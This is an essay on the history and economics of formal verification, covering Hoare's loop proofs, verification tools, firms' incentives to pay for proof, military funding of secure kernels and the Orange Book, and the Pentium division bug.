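# Who paid for formal verification: industrial demand, public money and the prospects for AI assurance

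## What formal verification is and when a firm will pay for it

Formal verification is the use of machine-checked mathematical proof to show that a computer chip or program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must and must not do. It is part of a wider family of techniques called formal methods, which also includes ways of specifying and modelling a design without proving everything about it. Engineers use formal verification mostly where a defect would be expensive or dangerous, such as in processors, operating-system kernels, cryptographic code and aircraft controls. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare argued in the 1960s that programs could be reasoned about mathematically, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of American public support for computing.

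Most software still ships without a proof because someone has to want one enough to pay for it. Who paid for proofs in the past, and what they paid for, matters to anyone who hopes that customers' demand for reliable AI will fund good evidence that AI systems are safe. A very small program is enough to show what a proof provides.

### A proof about five lines of code

In 1969 Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, worked through a program that divides x by y by subtracting y again and again:

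```
r := x
q := 0
while y ≤ r do
    r := r − y
    q := 1 + q
```

When the loop stops, q holds the quotient and r holds the remainder. With x = 17 and y = 5, r falls from 17 to 12, then 7, then 2, while q rises to 3.

The precondition, which must hold before the program starts, is here that x and y are non-negative whole numbers. The postcondition, which must hold when it stops, is that x = r + y·q and r < y. Together they form the specification. Hoare wrote the claim that a program meets its specification as P {Q} R, meaning that if P is true before program Q runs, R is true when Q finishes.

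Nobody knows in advance how many times the loop will run. Hoare handles this with an invariant, a statement that is true every time the computer reaches the top of the loop. For division the invariant is x = r + y·q. In the example, 17 equals 17 + 5·0, then 12 + 5·1, then 7 + 5·2, then 2 + 5·3. The proof for all numbers goes like this.

1. At the start, r = x and q = 0. The invariant becomes x = x + y·0, which is true.
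2. One pass through the loop preserves the invariant. Hoare's axiom of assignment runs backwards: for a statement about q to hold after "q := 1 + q", the same statement with 1 + q in place of q must hold before. So x = r + y·q holds at the end of the pass if x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) held at its beginning. Multiply out, and the y's cancel to leave x = r + y·q, which is the invariant again. The test y ≤ r guarantees that r − y is not negative.
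3. The loop stops only when y ≤ r is false, so at that point r < y. The invariant still holds. Those two facts are the postcondition.

Hoare's general rule for loops has the same shape. If one pass preserves P whenever the loop condition B is true, then P is true and B is false when the loop ends. His fully formal version of the division proof takes twelve lines, each citing an axiom, a rule or a small lemma, and he called it "excessively tedious".

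The twelve lines do not prove that the program finishes. If y is 0, the loop subtracts nothing and runs for ever, yet the lines remain valid because Hoare's notation covers only programs that finish. Proving termination requires a separate argument that each pass makes definite progress and that only finitely many such passes are possible. If y is at least 1, r falls by at least 1 on each pass and cannot go below zero, so the loop ends after at most x passes. The precondition therefore has to include y > 0.

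Suppose the programmer had typed y < r where the program needs y ≤ r. A test that divides 17 by 5 still gives 3 remainder 2 and passes, but dividing 15 by 5 gives 2 remainder 5, which is wrong. A tester finds the mistake only by trying a division that should leave no remainder, but anyone attempting the proof gets stuck at step 3, because the loop now stops when r ≤ y, and r < y does not follow.

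The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that tests can reveal bugs but never establish that there are none, though the essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that he allowed an exception for functions with few enough inputs to try them all. A computer can try all 65,536 pairs of 8-bit numbers in a moment. Two 64-bit numbers make about 3.4 × 10^38 pairs, which would take some 10^22 years at a billion tests a second. The algebra in step 2 is the same length for both sizes.

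### Three families of tools

Proofs about real systems are far too long to write and check by hand. In 1999 the National Research Council said the available tools could handle only problems that could be described in a few dozen pages. Tools have improved a great deal since then. They differ mainly in how much of the work a person still has to do.

In model checking, an engineer gives a program a model of the system and a property to check, often written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events ("every request eventually gets an answer"). The program automatically explores every state the model can reach and, if it finds a violation, prints the steps that led to it. Engineers value that printout as much as the guarantee. Model checking suits chips and communication protocols, where errors come from rare combinations of events, such as a lost message or two travel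 agents booking the same seat at once. Large systems are hard to check because each additional bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so a hundred bits allow about 10^30. Model checkers can handle many states at once, but people often still have to simplify the model or cap the number of steps, and the guarantee then covers only the simplified model or that number of steps.

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver automates individual steps of logic and arithmetic. For step 2 above, a verification tool would have the solver search for values such that x = r + y·q and y ≤ r both hold but x = (r − y) + y·(1 + q) does not. The step is sound if the solver proves that no such values exist, and any values it finds are a clue to the bug. The solver may also stop without an answer, because no procedure can settle every question about multiplication of whole numbers. A programmer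 with some training must still write the preconditions, postconditions and invariants, though tools can generate candidates for the simpler invariants. The resulting guarantee covers inputs of any size, provided that the solver and the tool that translates code into logic are free of error.

With a proof assistant, such as Rocq, Isabelle or Lean, a person or, more recently, an AI system writes the argument, and the software checks every inference and automates some routine steps. A small core does the checking, so the user has to trust very little code. Proof assistants can handle almost any property that a mathematician could state, including properties of programs with no bound on their memory. Proofs require a lot of specialist labour. The proof of seL4, an operating-system kernel, took many person-years. The families of methods overlap, since proof assistants can hand routine steps to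 SMT solvers and many model checkers contain solvers.

### What a proof leaves out

Computer scientists use "correct" in a narrow sense, which the National Research Council defines as consistency with a specification. Hoare's specification for division omits the requirement that x and y end with the values they began with. A program that sets x, r and q to zero therefore meets it for any positive y, because x = r + y·q and r < y both hold, even though the program divides nothing. Hoare himself called his formula a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. Such omissions are much easier to make for larger systems than for five lines of arithmetic, and some large systems barely have a specification. The National Research Council thought it a forbidding task to write exact preconditions and postconditions for a word processor whose informal manual runs to hundreds of pages.

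A proof about a program also assumes that the machine running it behaves as expected. Hoare listed three things a computer might do when a sum exceeds the largest number it can hold: stop, stay at the maximum, or wrap round to zero. A program whose proof relies on one convention can fail on a machine that follows another. The compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, may also introduce an error, and the chip may compute wrongly, as Intel's Pentium did in 1994, costing the company $475 million. Hoare proposed proving the compiler and the circuits correct too, which would leave the reliability of the electronics as the only limit on confidence. These extra proofs add to the expense of verification.

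A proof also relies on assumptions about the system's surroundings. The proof of the division loop assumes that no other program alters r while the loop runs. A proof about a network protocol may assume that messages can arrive late but are never garbled, and a proof about a braking system may assume that the sensor reports the true speed. If such an assumption fails, the system can misbehave even though the theorem is still true.

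The computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers of some code that "I have only proved it correct, not tried it." The University of Washington (2014) used the line to teach students why they need several kinds of checking. A machine-checked proof removes the risk of a slip in the reasoning but not the other risks, so a sensible buyer also tests verified software and expects the chance of a defect to fall, though not to zero.

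### The firm's calculation

That expectation is enough to work out when a firm should pay. Let p0 be the probability of a serious defect without verification, p1 the probability with it, L the loss the firm would bear from such a defect, and C the cost of the work. Leaving other benefits aside, the firm gains if (p0 − p1) × L is greater than C.

Suppose verification costs $8 million and cuts the chance of a defect from 2% to 0.5%. A defect would cost the firm $500 million in recalls, lawsuits and lost sales, and would cost other people a further $2 billion. The firm's expected saving is 1.5% of $500 million, or $7.5 million, which is less than the cost of verification, so the firm declines. Counting everyone's losses, the expected saving is 1.5% of $2.5 billion, or $37.5 million, so the firm's decision leaves society an expected $29.5 million worse off.

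Verification would become worthwhile for the firm if it bore even a small part of the harm to others. Its own loss would have to exceed about $533 million, so liability for less than 2% of the outside damage would be enough. Verification would also be worthwhile if customers together paid an extra half a million dollars or more for a product with a proof behind it. Reliability demand here means what buyers and sellers will pay to avoid failures whose cost falls on them. It can reflect customers' losses if customers understand the risk and can tell a verified product from an unverified one. It cannot reflect bystanders' losses, because bystanders buy nothing from the firm.

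Real firms have less information than this example assumes. Nobody can measure a 2% chance of a defect in a product that does not exist yet, and if the true chance were 2.2% and verification still reduced it to 0.5%, verification would be worth buying. The possibility of bankruptcy also lowers what a firm will pay. A firm worth $300 million cannot lose $500 million, so its owners would rationally value the same verification at only $4.5 million.

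Hoare thought that cost would eventually favour proof. In 1969 testing often took more than half the time of a programming project, and removing errors could account for two thirds of the expense once machine time was properly counted. A proof that replaced some of that testing would recover part of its cost; in the invented case, saving $600,000 of tests would be enough to justify it. Hoare also observed that errors found after release cost even more, and that users bore a large part of that expense when the software came from computer manufacturers. He offered this as a reason to prove programs, and for society it is one, but a manufacturer that counted only its own costs could see it as a reason not to pay for proof.

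### Research that others can use

Paying for a better method raises a different problem. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a $30 million tool would save each of twenty firms $4 million. The firms would save $80 million in total, but no single firm will spend $30 million to save $4 million. If all twenty share the bill, each pays $1.5 million and comes out $2.5 million ahead. But if the tool will be free to everyone once it exists, a firm that lets the others pay keeps its whole $4 million saving. Eight firms could split the cost and still come out slightly ahead, but each of the twenty would do better if others paid.

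Economists call a benefit that goes to parties other than the payer a spillover. Richard Nelson (1959) and Kenneth Arrow (1962) used this idea to make a general argument that private firms spend too little on research. Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* gave three reasons. First, research is risky, and nobody will insure it because an insured researcher has less reason to succeed. Second, its results are hard to appropriate, meaning to keep or charge for, because employees change jobs, using an idea tends to reveal it, and buyers cannot judge what information is worth until they have seen it, when they no longer need to pay for it. Third, knowledge costs the same to produce whether one firm uses it or twenty, so any price above the cost of passing it on excludes someone who could have benefited.

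Arrow expected the shortfall to be greatest in basic research, because its results serve only as material for other research and their eventual value is hard to predict. How much of the value firms fail to capture is uncertain. *R and D is a huge externality*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, relays an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that firms capture perhaps 2% of the value of the technologies they develop. That figure is second-hand and not specific to verification, but the lone toolmaker above would capture only 5%, or $4 million out of $80 million.

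The argument that private firms do too little basic research allows for their doing some, as the National Research Council stresses. A large corporation can insure itself by spreading risk over many projects, and one with eight product lines that each saved $4 million would build the $30 million tool alone. Bell Laboratories, IBM and General Electric all produced important computing theory. Such corporate laboratories have become less typical, and Suh (2022), a Duke University dissertation, describes how universities and venture-backed start-ups gradually displaced them over four decades. Firms in an industry can also pool money in a joint research institute, an arrangement Arrow mentioned with approval, if they can stop too many members from leaving the others to pay.

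Firms have selfish reasons to publish, too. AcaWiki's *Why do firms do basic research (with their own money)?*, a summary of an article by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, lists two: taking part in a research community is often the best way to keep up with it, and in markets such as government contracting it can show buyers that the firm is competent. Firms also benefit from research done elsewhere. The National Research Council notes that much expertise is never published and moves with the people who have it, so a public grant that trains a doctoral student also subsidises the company that later hires the student. Competition can produce too much research when rivals duplicate one another's work in a race to market. On the evidence the National Research Council reviewed, this does not overturn the general argument that firms underinvest in research, but it suggests that they can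 spend too much on one line of work and neglect another.

Nelson (2006), in *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, stood by most of his early paper but found it misleading to treat universities merely as a fix for market failure, because they have their own traditions and ways of advancing a science. He also conceded that he had been wrong to assume basic findings could not be patented, but he did not think patents were a remedy, because their holders can shut out competing researchers.

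### Use, tools and foundational research

A payer can therefore buy three things under the name of formal verification, and the division loop illustrates each. A company that has its engineers prove its own division routine correct is paying to use existing methods. This benefits its product and anyone a defect would have harmed, but the company will spend too little on it when most of the harm would fall on outsiders. A company that pays for a program to find loop invariants automatically is improving a tool. It can keep the program to itself, sell it or give it away, and how much of the benefit goes to others depends on that choice. The third is foundational research, which is work on logics, algorithms and provers that has no product in view and produces results others can use freely. Hoare's rule for loops is an example, since every later tool for reasoning about loops can use it without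 paying him.

The boundaries are blurred. Nelson put computer science among the fields where researchers pursue deep understanding with practical problems in mind, and one grant may pay for both a theorem and a working prover. The distinction still matters to the history, because a company can spend heavily on using formal verification for years while contributing almost nothing to the underlying logic.

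The two invented examples can be combined. Suppose the $30 million tool halves the $8 million cost of verification. The firm that declined verification would now buy it, paying $4 million for an expected saving of $7.5 million, and outsiders' expected losses would fall by $30 million. None of the twenty firms deciding whether to fund the tool would include that reduction in its budget, because the benefit goes to outsiders.

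## Public and military money for the first program provers, 1967 to the 1990s

Governments paid for most of the early research on program proof, and the results were open. Hoare, for example, published his rule for loops while he held a university post in Belfast. Some of the money went to theorists as small grants. The rest came through military contracts for computers that could protect secret information, and the military buyers soon wanted more proof than anyone could deliver.

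### Grants for theory

In 1967 Robert Floyd published the method that Hoare built on. It attaches a statement to each point in a program's flowchart and requires a proof that, for every step, if the statement before it is true, the statement after it will be too. Floyd was then at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) paid for much of the computing research. Hoare's university was publicly funded too. The National Research Council traced four areas of theory (state machines, computational complexity, program correctness and cryptography) and found that governments had supported all the major foreign contributions it examined and that none had come from foreign industry.

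In the United States, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the civilian agency for basic research, was the main payer. It funded most theoretical computer science, with nearly 400 projects by 1980. Theory was cheap and suited the agency's practice of funding individual researchers. Thomas Keenan, an NSF staff member, recalled that computer science had got its name "without much science in it", so the agency encouraged applicants to give every proposal some theoretical basis.

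In 1996 dollars, the NSF's spending on theoretical computer science rose 13% in 23 years, from $6.1 million in 1973 to $6.9 million in 1996. Verification received only part of this money. Over the same period, theory's share of the agency's budget for computing research fell from 20% to 7%.

Almost every American academic contribution that the National Research Council examined acknowledged federal money, most often from the NSF or the Office of Naval Research (ONR). The ONR dated from 1946, when, according to the council, the government wanted scientists to keep contributing to military problems after the war. ARPA seldom paid for theory directly, but its larger projects produced some. The funder could also determine who was able to use the results. Because they had NSF grants, researchers could publish their early work on public-key cryptography even though the National Security Agency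 (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, pressed them to keep it secret.

Companies also made important advances. Michael Rabin and Dana Scott wrote the definitive 1959 paper on finite state machines at IBM. Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns founded much of complexity theory at General Electric, and Claude Shannon apparently worked on information theory at Bell Laboratories for ten years before publishing it. According to the National Research Council, companies did this work partly because some of it began before the NSF existed, and partly because a few large laboratories let their researchers pursue long-term questions alongside useful ones. But federal contracts also supported more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s, and Hartmanis continued his work at Cornell with NSF support.

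Industry also contributed to program correctness, but on a smaller scale. Harlan Mills of IBM promoted structured programming, the practice of writing programs in a form that people can reason about. Colin West, also at IBM, automatically checked a proposed international communications standard, which started the analysis of network protocols.

### LCF and the Boyer–Moore prover

Robin Milner built the first version of LCF (Logic for Computable Functions) in the early 1970s at Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory, which ARPA funded. The user typed proof commands and the program checked each step. But long proofs filled the computer's memory, and users had no safe way to add their own commands.

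Milner moved to Edinburgh, where he and his colleagues solved both problems with money from Britain's Science Research Council. They designed a programming language, ML, with a special data type for theorems. Only the functions that implement the logic's rules of inference can create a value of that type. One such function takes the theorem "A" and the theorem "if A then B" and returns the theorem "B". Users can write programs of any complexity to search for proofs. A bug in such a program may make the search fail, but it cannot produce a false theorem, because every theorem has to come from one of those few functions. For the same reason, the computer does not have to store the proof. Isabelle descends directly from LCF, and Rocq and Lean share its principle of a small trusted core.

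Robert Boyer and J Strother Moore, who also began in Edinburgh, wanted the machine to find more of the argument itself. In their prover, the user defines some functions and states a conjecture. The prover simplifies the conjecture using known facts and, when that is not enough, tries induction. It proves the claim for zero, then proves that if the claim holds for one number it holds for the next. When the attempt fails, the user reads the output to work out what is missing and proposes an intermediate lemma. By the 1970s Boyer was at SRI International, a research institute in California, and Moore was at Xerox's research centre nearby, according to *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust*, MacKenzie and Pottinger's 1997 history of the American military's interest in verification. So a private company bore some of the cost, alongside the NSF and ONR. Both men moved to the University of Texas at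 Austin in the early 1980s. Chip makers later adopted descendants of both LCF and the Boyer–Moore prover.

SRI used the prover to automate proofs about secure operating systems, with grants from agencies that had secrets to protect.

### Why the armed forces wanted proof

Defence agencies used to run computers one job at a time, in locked vaults, but the time-sharing systems of the 1960s let many people use a machine at once. Universities mainly wanted to stop one user's program from overwriting another's. At a conference in 1967, Bernard Peters of the NSA explained that the military had to treat every program as hostile and prevent unauthorised reading as well as writing.

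*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes two of the customers. The Military Airlift Command ran a mostly unclassified cargo and passenger service but occasionally had to keep a mission secret, and it wanted people without clearances to keep using the same computers. The Air Force Data Service Center wanted programmers with Secret clearances to build models that analysts would run on Top Secret data. No existing system could do either safely. In 1972 a panel under the consultant James Anderson estimated that the resulting inefficiency cost the Air Force $100 million a year. It proposed an $8 million research programme that, if it succeeded, would have paid for itself within a month. The Air Force bore the loss itself, so it had a reason to pay that a firm facing only a small share of the damage would lack.

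Testing gave the Air Force little assurance that its systems were secure. The teams it sent to break in always succeeded, even after programmers had spent millions of dollars on repairs. Major Roger Schell, who had commissioned the Anderson study, pointed out that a system might survive only because the team attacking it lacked imagination. He proposed moving all the security functions into a "security kernel", a small program that every request for data would have to pass through. A demonstration kernel written at MITRE, a non-profit contractor to the Air Force, had about 1,000 instructions and seemed small enough to prove correct.

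A proof also needed a definition of security. David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of MITRE developed the most influential one with Air Force money. Its first rule, "no read up", stops a user with a Secret clearance from reading a Top Secret file. But a general might still run a program that does its advertised job while quietly copying Top Secret data into an unclassified file. The second rule, "no write down", therefore bars any program that is reading Top Secret data from writing to a file with a lower classification.

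Bell and LaPadula proved that a system stays secure if it starts in a secure state and every permitted change keeps it secure. Security is an invariant here, like the one for the division loop, so a verifier has to check each kind of operation only once.

Real computers did not fit the rules neatly. The program that manages a shared printer has to read Top Secret documents and also send unclassified ones to their own queue, which breaks "no write down". Designers had to exempt such programs and then prove separately that each exemption was justified. Programs could also communicate without breaking any rule, through what specialists call covert channels. If a computer refuses to let anyone change a file while someone else is reading it, a Top Secret program can send a message by opening and closing an unclassified file in a pattern. An uncleared program can recover the message, one bit at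 a time, by noting when its own attempts to write to the file fail.

In 1985, John McLean of the Naval Research Laboratory challenged the definition itself. He described a "System Z" that responds to any request by downgrading every user and file to the lowest classification. He claimed that Bell and LaPadula's theorem held for this system, although it protects nothing. Specialists disagree about whether his example refutes the model.

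### What the contracts produced

From 1972 the Air Force, ARPA and the computer maker Honeywell funded secure versions of existing systems. The most ambitious project, Guardian, was meant to add a security kernel to Multics, a time-sharing system developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Some senior Air Force officials never fully backed Guardian because they believed that industry would solve any problem worth solving. The funding collapsed in 1976. ARPA stepped in, and by the late 1970s it was wholly or partly funding at least four secure operating systems. The NSA funded another at SRI, though it did not let its grantees name it as their funder.

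The contractors depended heavily on government funding. The System Development Corporation, which worked on several of these projects, received most of its money from the Defense Department and other agencies, according to *If A1 is the Answer What was the Question*.

Few of the proofs were completed. SRI began its Provably Secure Operating System in 1973 and produced a 400-page formal specification. In 1980 its designers suggested that the initials PSOS might stand for "potentially secure operating system", because they had proved only a little about the code. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles verified 35 to 40% of a kernel and never finished. The Defense Department gave the contract for Autodin II, a secure network, to a team that promised formal verification, but the request for proposals had not defined the term. The parties went to court over what "formal specification"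 meant. The department cancelled the network in 1982, when it was two and a half years late.

Specialists succeeded in verifying the code of the Encrypted Packet Interface, a program of just over 4,000 lines, with Gypsy, a tool from the University of Texas. An estimate based on that project put the output of one specialist at two to six verified lines a day. At that rate, one person would need between three and nine years to verify the whole program. Fewer than 200 people in the world could do such work.

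### The Orange Book

Stephen Walker, who had run ARPA's computer security research, moved to the office of the Secretary of Defense in 1978. He wanted manufacturers to build security into ordinary products for sale to anyone, and a government centre to judge the results. Public money would still support verification tools, which were his main technical priority, but companies would now pay to use the tools, expecting secure products to sell.

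The centre opened in 1981 as part of the NSA. Its criteria became known as the Orange Book, and their classes run from D, for minimal protection, up to A1. Lipner dates the book's publication to August 1983, while MacKenzie and Pottinger treat the 1983 text as a final draft and the 1985 edition as definitive. The counts below are totals of the evaluations in Lipner's history, including repeat evaluations of the same product.

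| Class | What it adds | Evaluations, 1984–1998 |
|---|---|---|
| C1 and C2 | Users control who sees their files; C2 adds controls such as audit records | 33 |
| B1 | Security labels and compulsory rules based on them | 28 |
| B2 | A documented formal model of the security policy | 6 |
| B3 | A convincing argument that the design fits the model | 5 |
| A1 | Formal verification of the design with an approved tool | 4 |

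Even A1 required a proof only about the design. Early drafts had included a higher class, A2, which would have extended the proof to the program's source code, but the final version omitted it because nobody could verify programs of the necessary size. In the division example, A1 would have required a proof that the written design divides correctly, and that proof would still have held if a programmer had then typed y < r for y ≤ r.

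Boyer and Moore called design proof a "travesty of mathematical proof" in 1985. They particularly distrusted projects in which one team wrote the code while another wrote the specification and proved properties of the specification alone. Peter Neumann, who led SRI's work, thought design proof was sensible. He argued that code proofs were worthless if the specification was wrong, and that by the time anyone had verified a product from top to bottom, its manufacturer would be three or four versions ahead. He wanted to look for flaws in designs, where he expected the effort to be most useful. Neumann was right about how much work full verification took, but a buyer could easily assume that an A1 rating meant the code had been proved correct, which Boyer and Moore knew it did not.

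The government also hampered the tools it had paid for. Developers of approved tools had to convert them to run on Multics, because the evaluation centre used it, just as everyone else was moving to smaller machines. The tools then came under export controls. Walker complained that the NSA had "burned up everybody's energy" on the conversions and then restricted who could use the results.

### Digital's VAX security kernel

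Digital Equipment Corporation decided to build an A1 system for its VAX computers. The system was a virtual machine monitor, a layer of software that lets several operating systems share one computer as if each had its own (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012, *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems*). Digital conceived the project in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full trials at customers' sites began only in late 1989.

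To meet security requirements, Digital kept the development computer in a locked cage inside a locked laboratory and disconnected it from the company network. The kernel grew to almost 50,000 executable statements. At the Gypsy rate, counting each statement as a line, one person would have needed between 36 and 109 years to prove all that code. The design alone needed a formal specification of more than 12,000 lines, which Digital never finished. Those involved still believed the kernel could earn an A1 rating, and the trials went very well.

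By then the product was out of date. The hardware it was designed for was slower and more expensive than the newest VAX models. To save time, the developers had left out support for Ethernet, the standard way of linking office computers, and potential customers complained. Many customers had also moved from shared machines to individual workstations, so they had less need for several secrecy levels on one computer. Digital had plans to address these problems but did not expect sales to cover the cost. Export controls would have hindered sales even to close NATO allies. In 1990 Steven Lipner, the manager responsible, cancelled the kernel because he expected it to lose money if it shipped. Some of his colleagues thought there were enough buyers.

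Other manufacturers' experience supports his judgement. Honeywell's SCOMP, the first system to win an A1 rating, sold fewer than 30 copies in its original version and never broke even. When Honeywell planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so the company aimed for B3. IBM built a B2 version of the Xenix operating system and gave it to Walker's consulting firm rather than continue to market it.

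The government had created the standard but did not reliably buy products that met it. Departments issued requests for proposals with strict security requirements and then waived them. Verification and evaluation took years and raised the price, so a purchasing officer could nearly always find a newer and cheaper system without a proof. Each such purchase left fewer customers to share the cost of the next verified product. The government may have failed to buy verified systems, even though it suffered the losses from leaks, because the purchasing officer had to budget for the proof while most of the damage from a leak would probably fall elsewhere in the government.

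Commercial customers did not fill the gap. Banks worried more about someone altering their records than about someone reading them, and they had no use for military classifications. In the late 1980s the evaluation centre turned to persuading agencies to buy systems in class C2, which required no proof, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

One notable success was Blacker, a set of devices that the System Development Corporation developed to secure the Defense Data Network. On the company's earlier projects, programmers could not follow the formal specifications, and the code was finished before the proofs. For Blacker, the company taught programmers the notation and had the proof team review the code as well. Blacker won its A1 rating in 1991, seven years after development began. The customer was the Defense Department, which had commissioned the devices for its own network and did not depend on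 a wider market.

### Would anyone believe such a proof?

Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis predicted trouble for program verification in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), before the Orange Book existed. They argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem after others have read the proof, explained it to colleagues, simplified it and used the result in their own work, which brings mistakes to light. A written derivation alone does not earn that trust. They thought nobody would do this work for proofs about programs, which are long and dull. A programmer who leaves the proof to a machine gets back thousands of lines that he will not read and a message that the program is verified. They also thought that success with small textbook algorithms was little evidence about real systems, whose specifications are as long and untidy as the programs and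 change just as often.

Dijkstra, who wanted programmers to develop a program and its proof together, replied to an early version of De Millo and his colleagues' paper in a note entitled *A Political Pamphlet from the Middle Ages*. The design of LCF suggests a more practical answer. A few functions check every inference, so people can scrutinise those functions instead of each proof, and every user of the system helps to test them. MacKenzie's later book *Mechanizing Proof* (2001) distinguishes formal proof, in which each step follows by a mechanical rule, from the rigorous argument that persuades other mathematicians. De Millo and his colleagues were right that most program proofs fail as rigorous arguments of this kind, but a machine can still check them as formal proofs.

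This answer does not cover the specification, which people have to read and judge, and the military projects support that part of the objection. At the System Development Corporation, work on one early formal specification fell so far behind that the team ended up deriving it from the code it was meant to govern. Blacker's proof team found problems early by reading design documents and code for many hours. A machine can check inferences, but the team still needed something quite like the social process described in the 1979 paper.

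### Hoare's question

In 1969 Hoare had expected the cost of errors to make proof worthwhile. In his 1996 paper *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, he acknowledged that formal proof had played only a small direct part. Programs had become far larger than anyone could verify, yet they failed less often than he and others had feared. He credited ordinary engineering: careful design reviews, well-aimed tests, the removal of errors from products already in wide use, and defensive programming, in which code checks for conditions that should never arise.

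Hoare himself gave part of the reply when he observed that research on proof had shaped how good programmers thought, even when they proved nothing. The National Research Council likewise found that preconditions, postconditions and invariants had entered every computer science curriculum, and that many major software firms had made structured programming compulsory. These benefits do not appear in the sales figures of verified products, and the public funders of the early theory could not have charged for them.

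Hoare's explanation also fits accidents better than attacks. Lipner reports that in the late 1990s independent researchers began exposing flaws in commercial software and showed that officially evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. This is weak evidence against proof, since the great majority of those products held ratings that did not require it. It does show a limit to removing errors after release, because attackers look for faults that nobody has yet run into in ordinary use.

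## The Pentium division bug and formal verification at chip makers

Chip makers took up formal verification without a government standard like the Orange Book, and they kept using it. Several were experimenting with formal tools before the Pentium division bug, which is usually given as the reason they adopted them, and the most important methods had come out of universities years earlier. The Pentium, a processor that Intel released in 1993, gave wrong answers to a few divisions. The fault cost Intel $475 million, and the loss led chip makers to spend more on proof.

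### How the divider went wrong

Long division produces an answer one digit at a time, and choosing each digit is the slow part. Intel's previous processor, the 486, worked in binary and produced one bit of the answer per clock cycle. The Pentium used a faster method called SRT, after its inventors Sweeney, Robertson and Tocher. It worked in base 4, so each digit was worth two bits.

The digits can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. Because digits can be negative, the divider can choose one that is slightly too big and subtract the excess at the next step. To divide 1.875 by 1, for example, it may first choose 2, which leaves a remainder of −0.125. It multiplies the remainder by 4, giving −0.5, and chooses −1. That leaves 0.5, which it multiplies by 4 to get 2, so it chooses 2 and nothing remains. The answer is 2 − 1/4 + 2/16, or 1.875.

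If p is the remainder, d the divisor and q the chosen digit, the next remainder is 4 × (p − q × d). *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) explains why p must never exceed 8/3 times d. The remaining digits are worth at most 2 + 2/4 + 2/16 + ... = 8/3, so they cannot make up for a larger remainder. This limit is an invariant, like x = r + y·q in Hoare's division loop. A proof that the divider is correct must show that every digit it can choose keeps p within the limit.

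The Pentium looked up each digit of the quotient in a table with 2,048 entries. Seven bits of the remainder selected the row and four bits of the divisor selected the column. Intel put 0 in the entries that a correct division never reaches. Five entries at the edge of the reachable part of the table also contained 0, but should have contained 2.

Tim Coe, an engineer at Vitesse Semiconductor, worked out how the divider operated by studying its wrong answers. He also found the best-known example, 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727. After the usual scaling, the divisor is just under 1.5, so the limit on p is just under 4. The first eight quotient digits (a 1, six −1s and a 2) are correct and leave a remainder of about 3.94. The next digit should be 2, but the table supplies 0, so the divider subtracts nothing and multiplies the remainder by 4, which gives 15.77. The register holds only numbers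 between −8 and 8, so 15.77 wraps round to −0.23. This loses 16, which at that stage is equivalent to 256 in the original dividend.

The Pentium gives 1.33374 instead of 1.33382 when dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727. Multiplying its answer by 3,145,727 should give 4,195,835 again, but the result is 4,195,579, which is 256 too small.

Such errors were rare, with Intel putting the odds at about one in nine billion for random pairs of numbers. To save time, the divider consulted the table before finishing all its additions, so its estimate of the remainder could be one row too low. It reached a faulty entry only after an unlucky series of these estimates.

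Intel said that it had calculated the table correctly but that a script had left out a few entries when copying it into the chip. Shirriff (2024), in *Intel's $475 million error*, examined the silicon under a microscope and reconstructed the table from the pattern of transistors. He found 16 missing entries, five of which cause errors. The divider happens never to reach the other 11. The missing entries follow a mathematical boundary. Because the divider's estimates could be low, the designers had to move some of the boundaries down by one row. They evidently also moved the top boundary, which should have stayed where it was. Pratt (2005), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, had suspected the same mistake from the pattern of wrong answers. Shirriff thinks that Intel's "script" was really the program that calculated the table.

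The two explanations call for different checks. If a script had dropped entries, comparing the chip with the intended table would have exposed the fault. The Pentium contained a test circuit that made this kind of comparison, but it missed the fault because the intended values were wrong. Finding a misplaced boundary requires checking the table against the mathematics of division.

In a third account, Robert Colwell, who designed Intel's next processor, wrote that engineers had relied on a faulty proof when they shrank the table to save space. Shirriff doubts this, because the circuit had eight unused rows that the engineers could have deleted. Pratt nevertheless thought the bug showed the danger of proofs checked by hand, since people who believe such a proof see less reason to check it by machine.

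Intel corrected the fault by putting 2 in all the unused entries on that side of the table. This removed the jagged boundary and made the circuit about a third smaller, so a correct table would have been cheaper to build.

### From a minor flaw to a $475 million charge

Intel's testers found the fault by mid-1994. The company thought it trivial and quietly corrected the design for later production. In October Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, got the wrong value for 1/824,633,702,441 on three Pentium computers. Intel's support staff brushed him off, so he emailed computer magazines and others who might be interested. A trade newspaper reported the fault on 7 November, and CNN did so two weeks later. By then customers were angry less about the fault than about Intel's policy of replacing a chip only if the owner could show a need for accurate division.

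Intel estimated that an ordinary spreadsheet user would meet the error once in 27,000 years, assuming 1,000 divisions a day. IBM estimated once in 24 days, assuming 4.2 million divisions a day and a much higher error rate per division. It stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December. *How Bad Is the Pentium FPU Bug?* (Gwennap, 1994) judged IBM's figures indefensible and noted that IBM sold competing processors. It took the risk to engineers more seriously, because a program that did 100 million divisions a day would produce an error about every three months.

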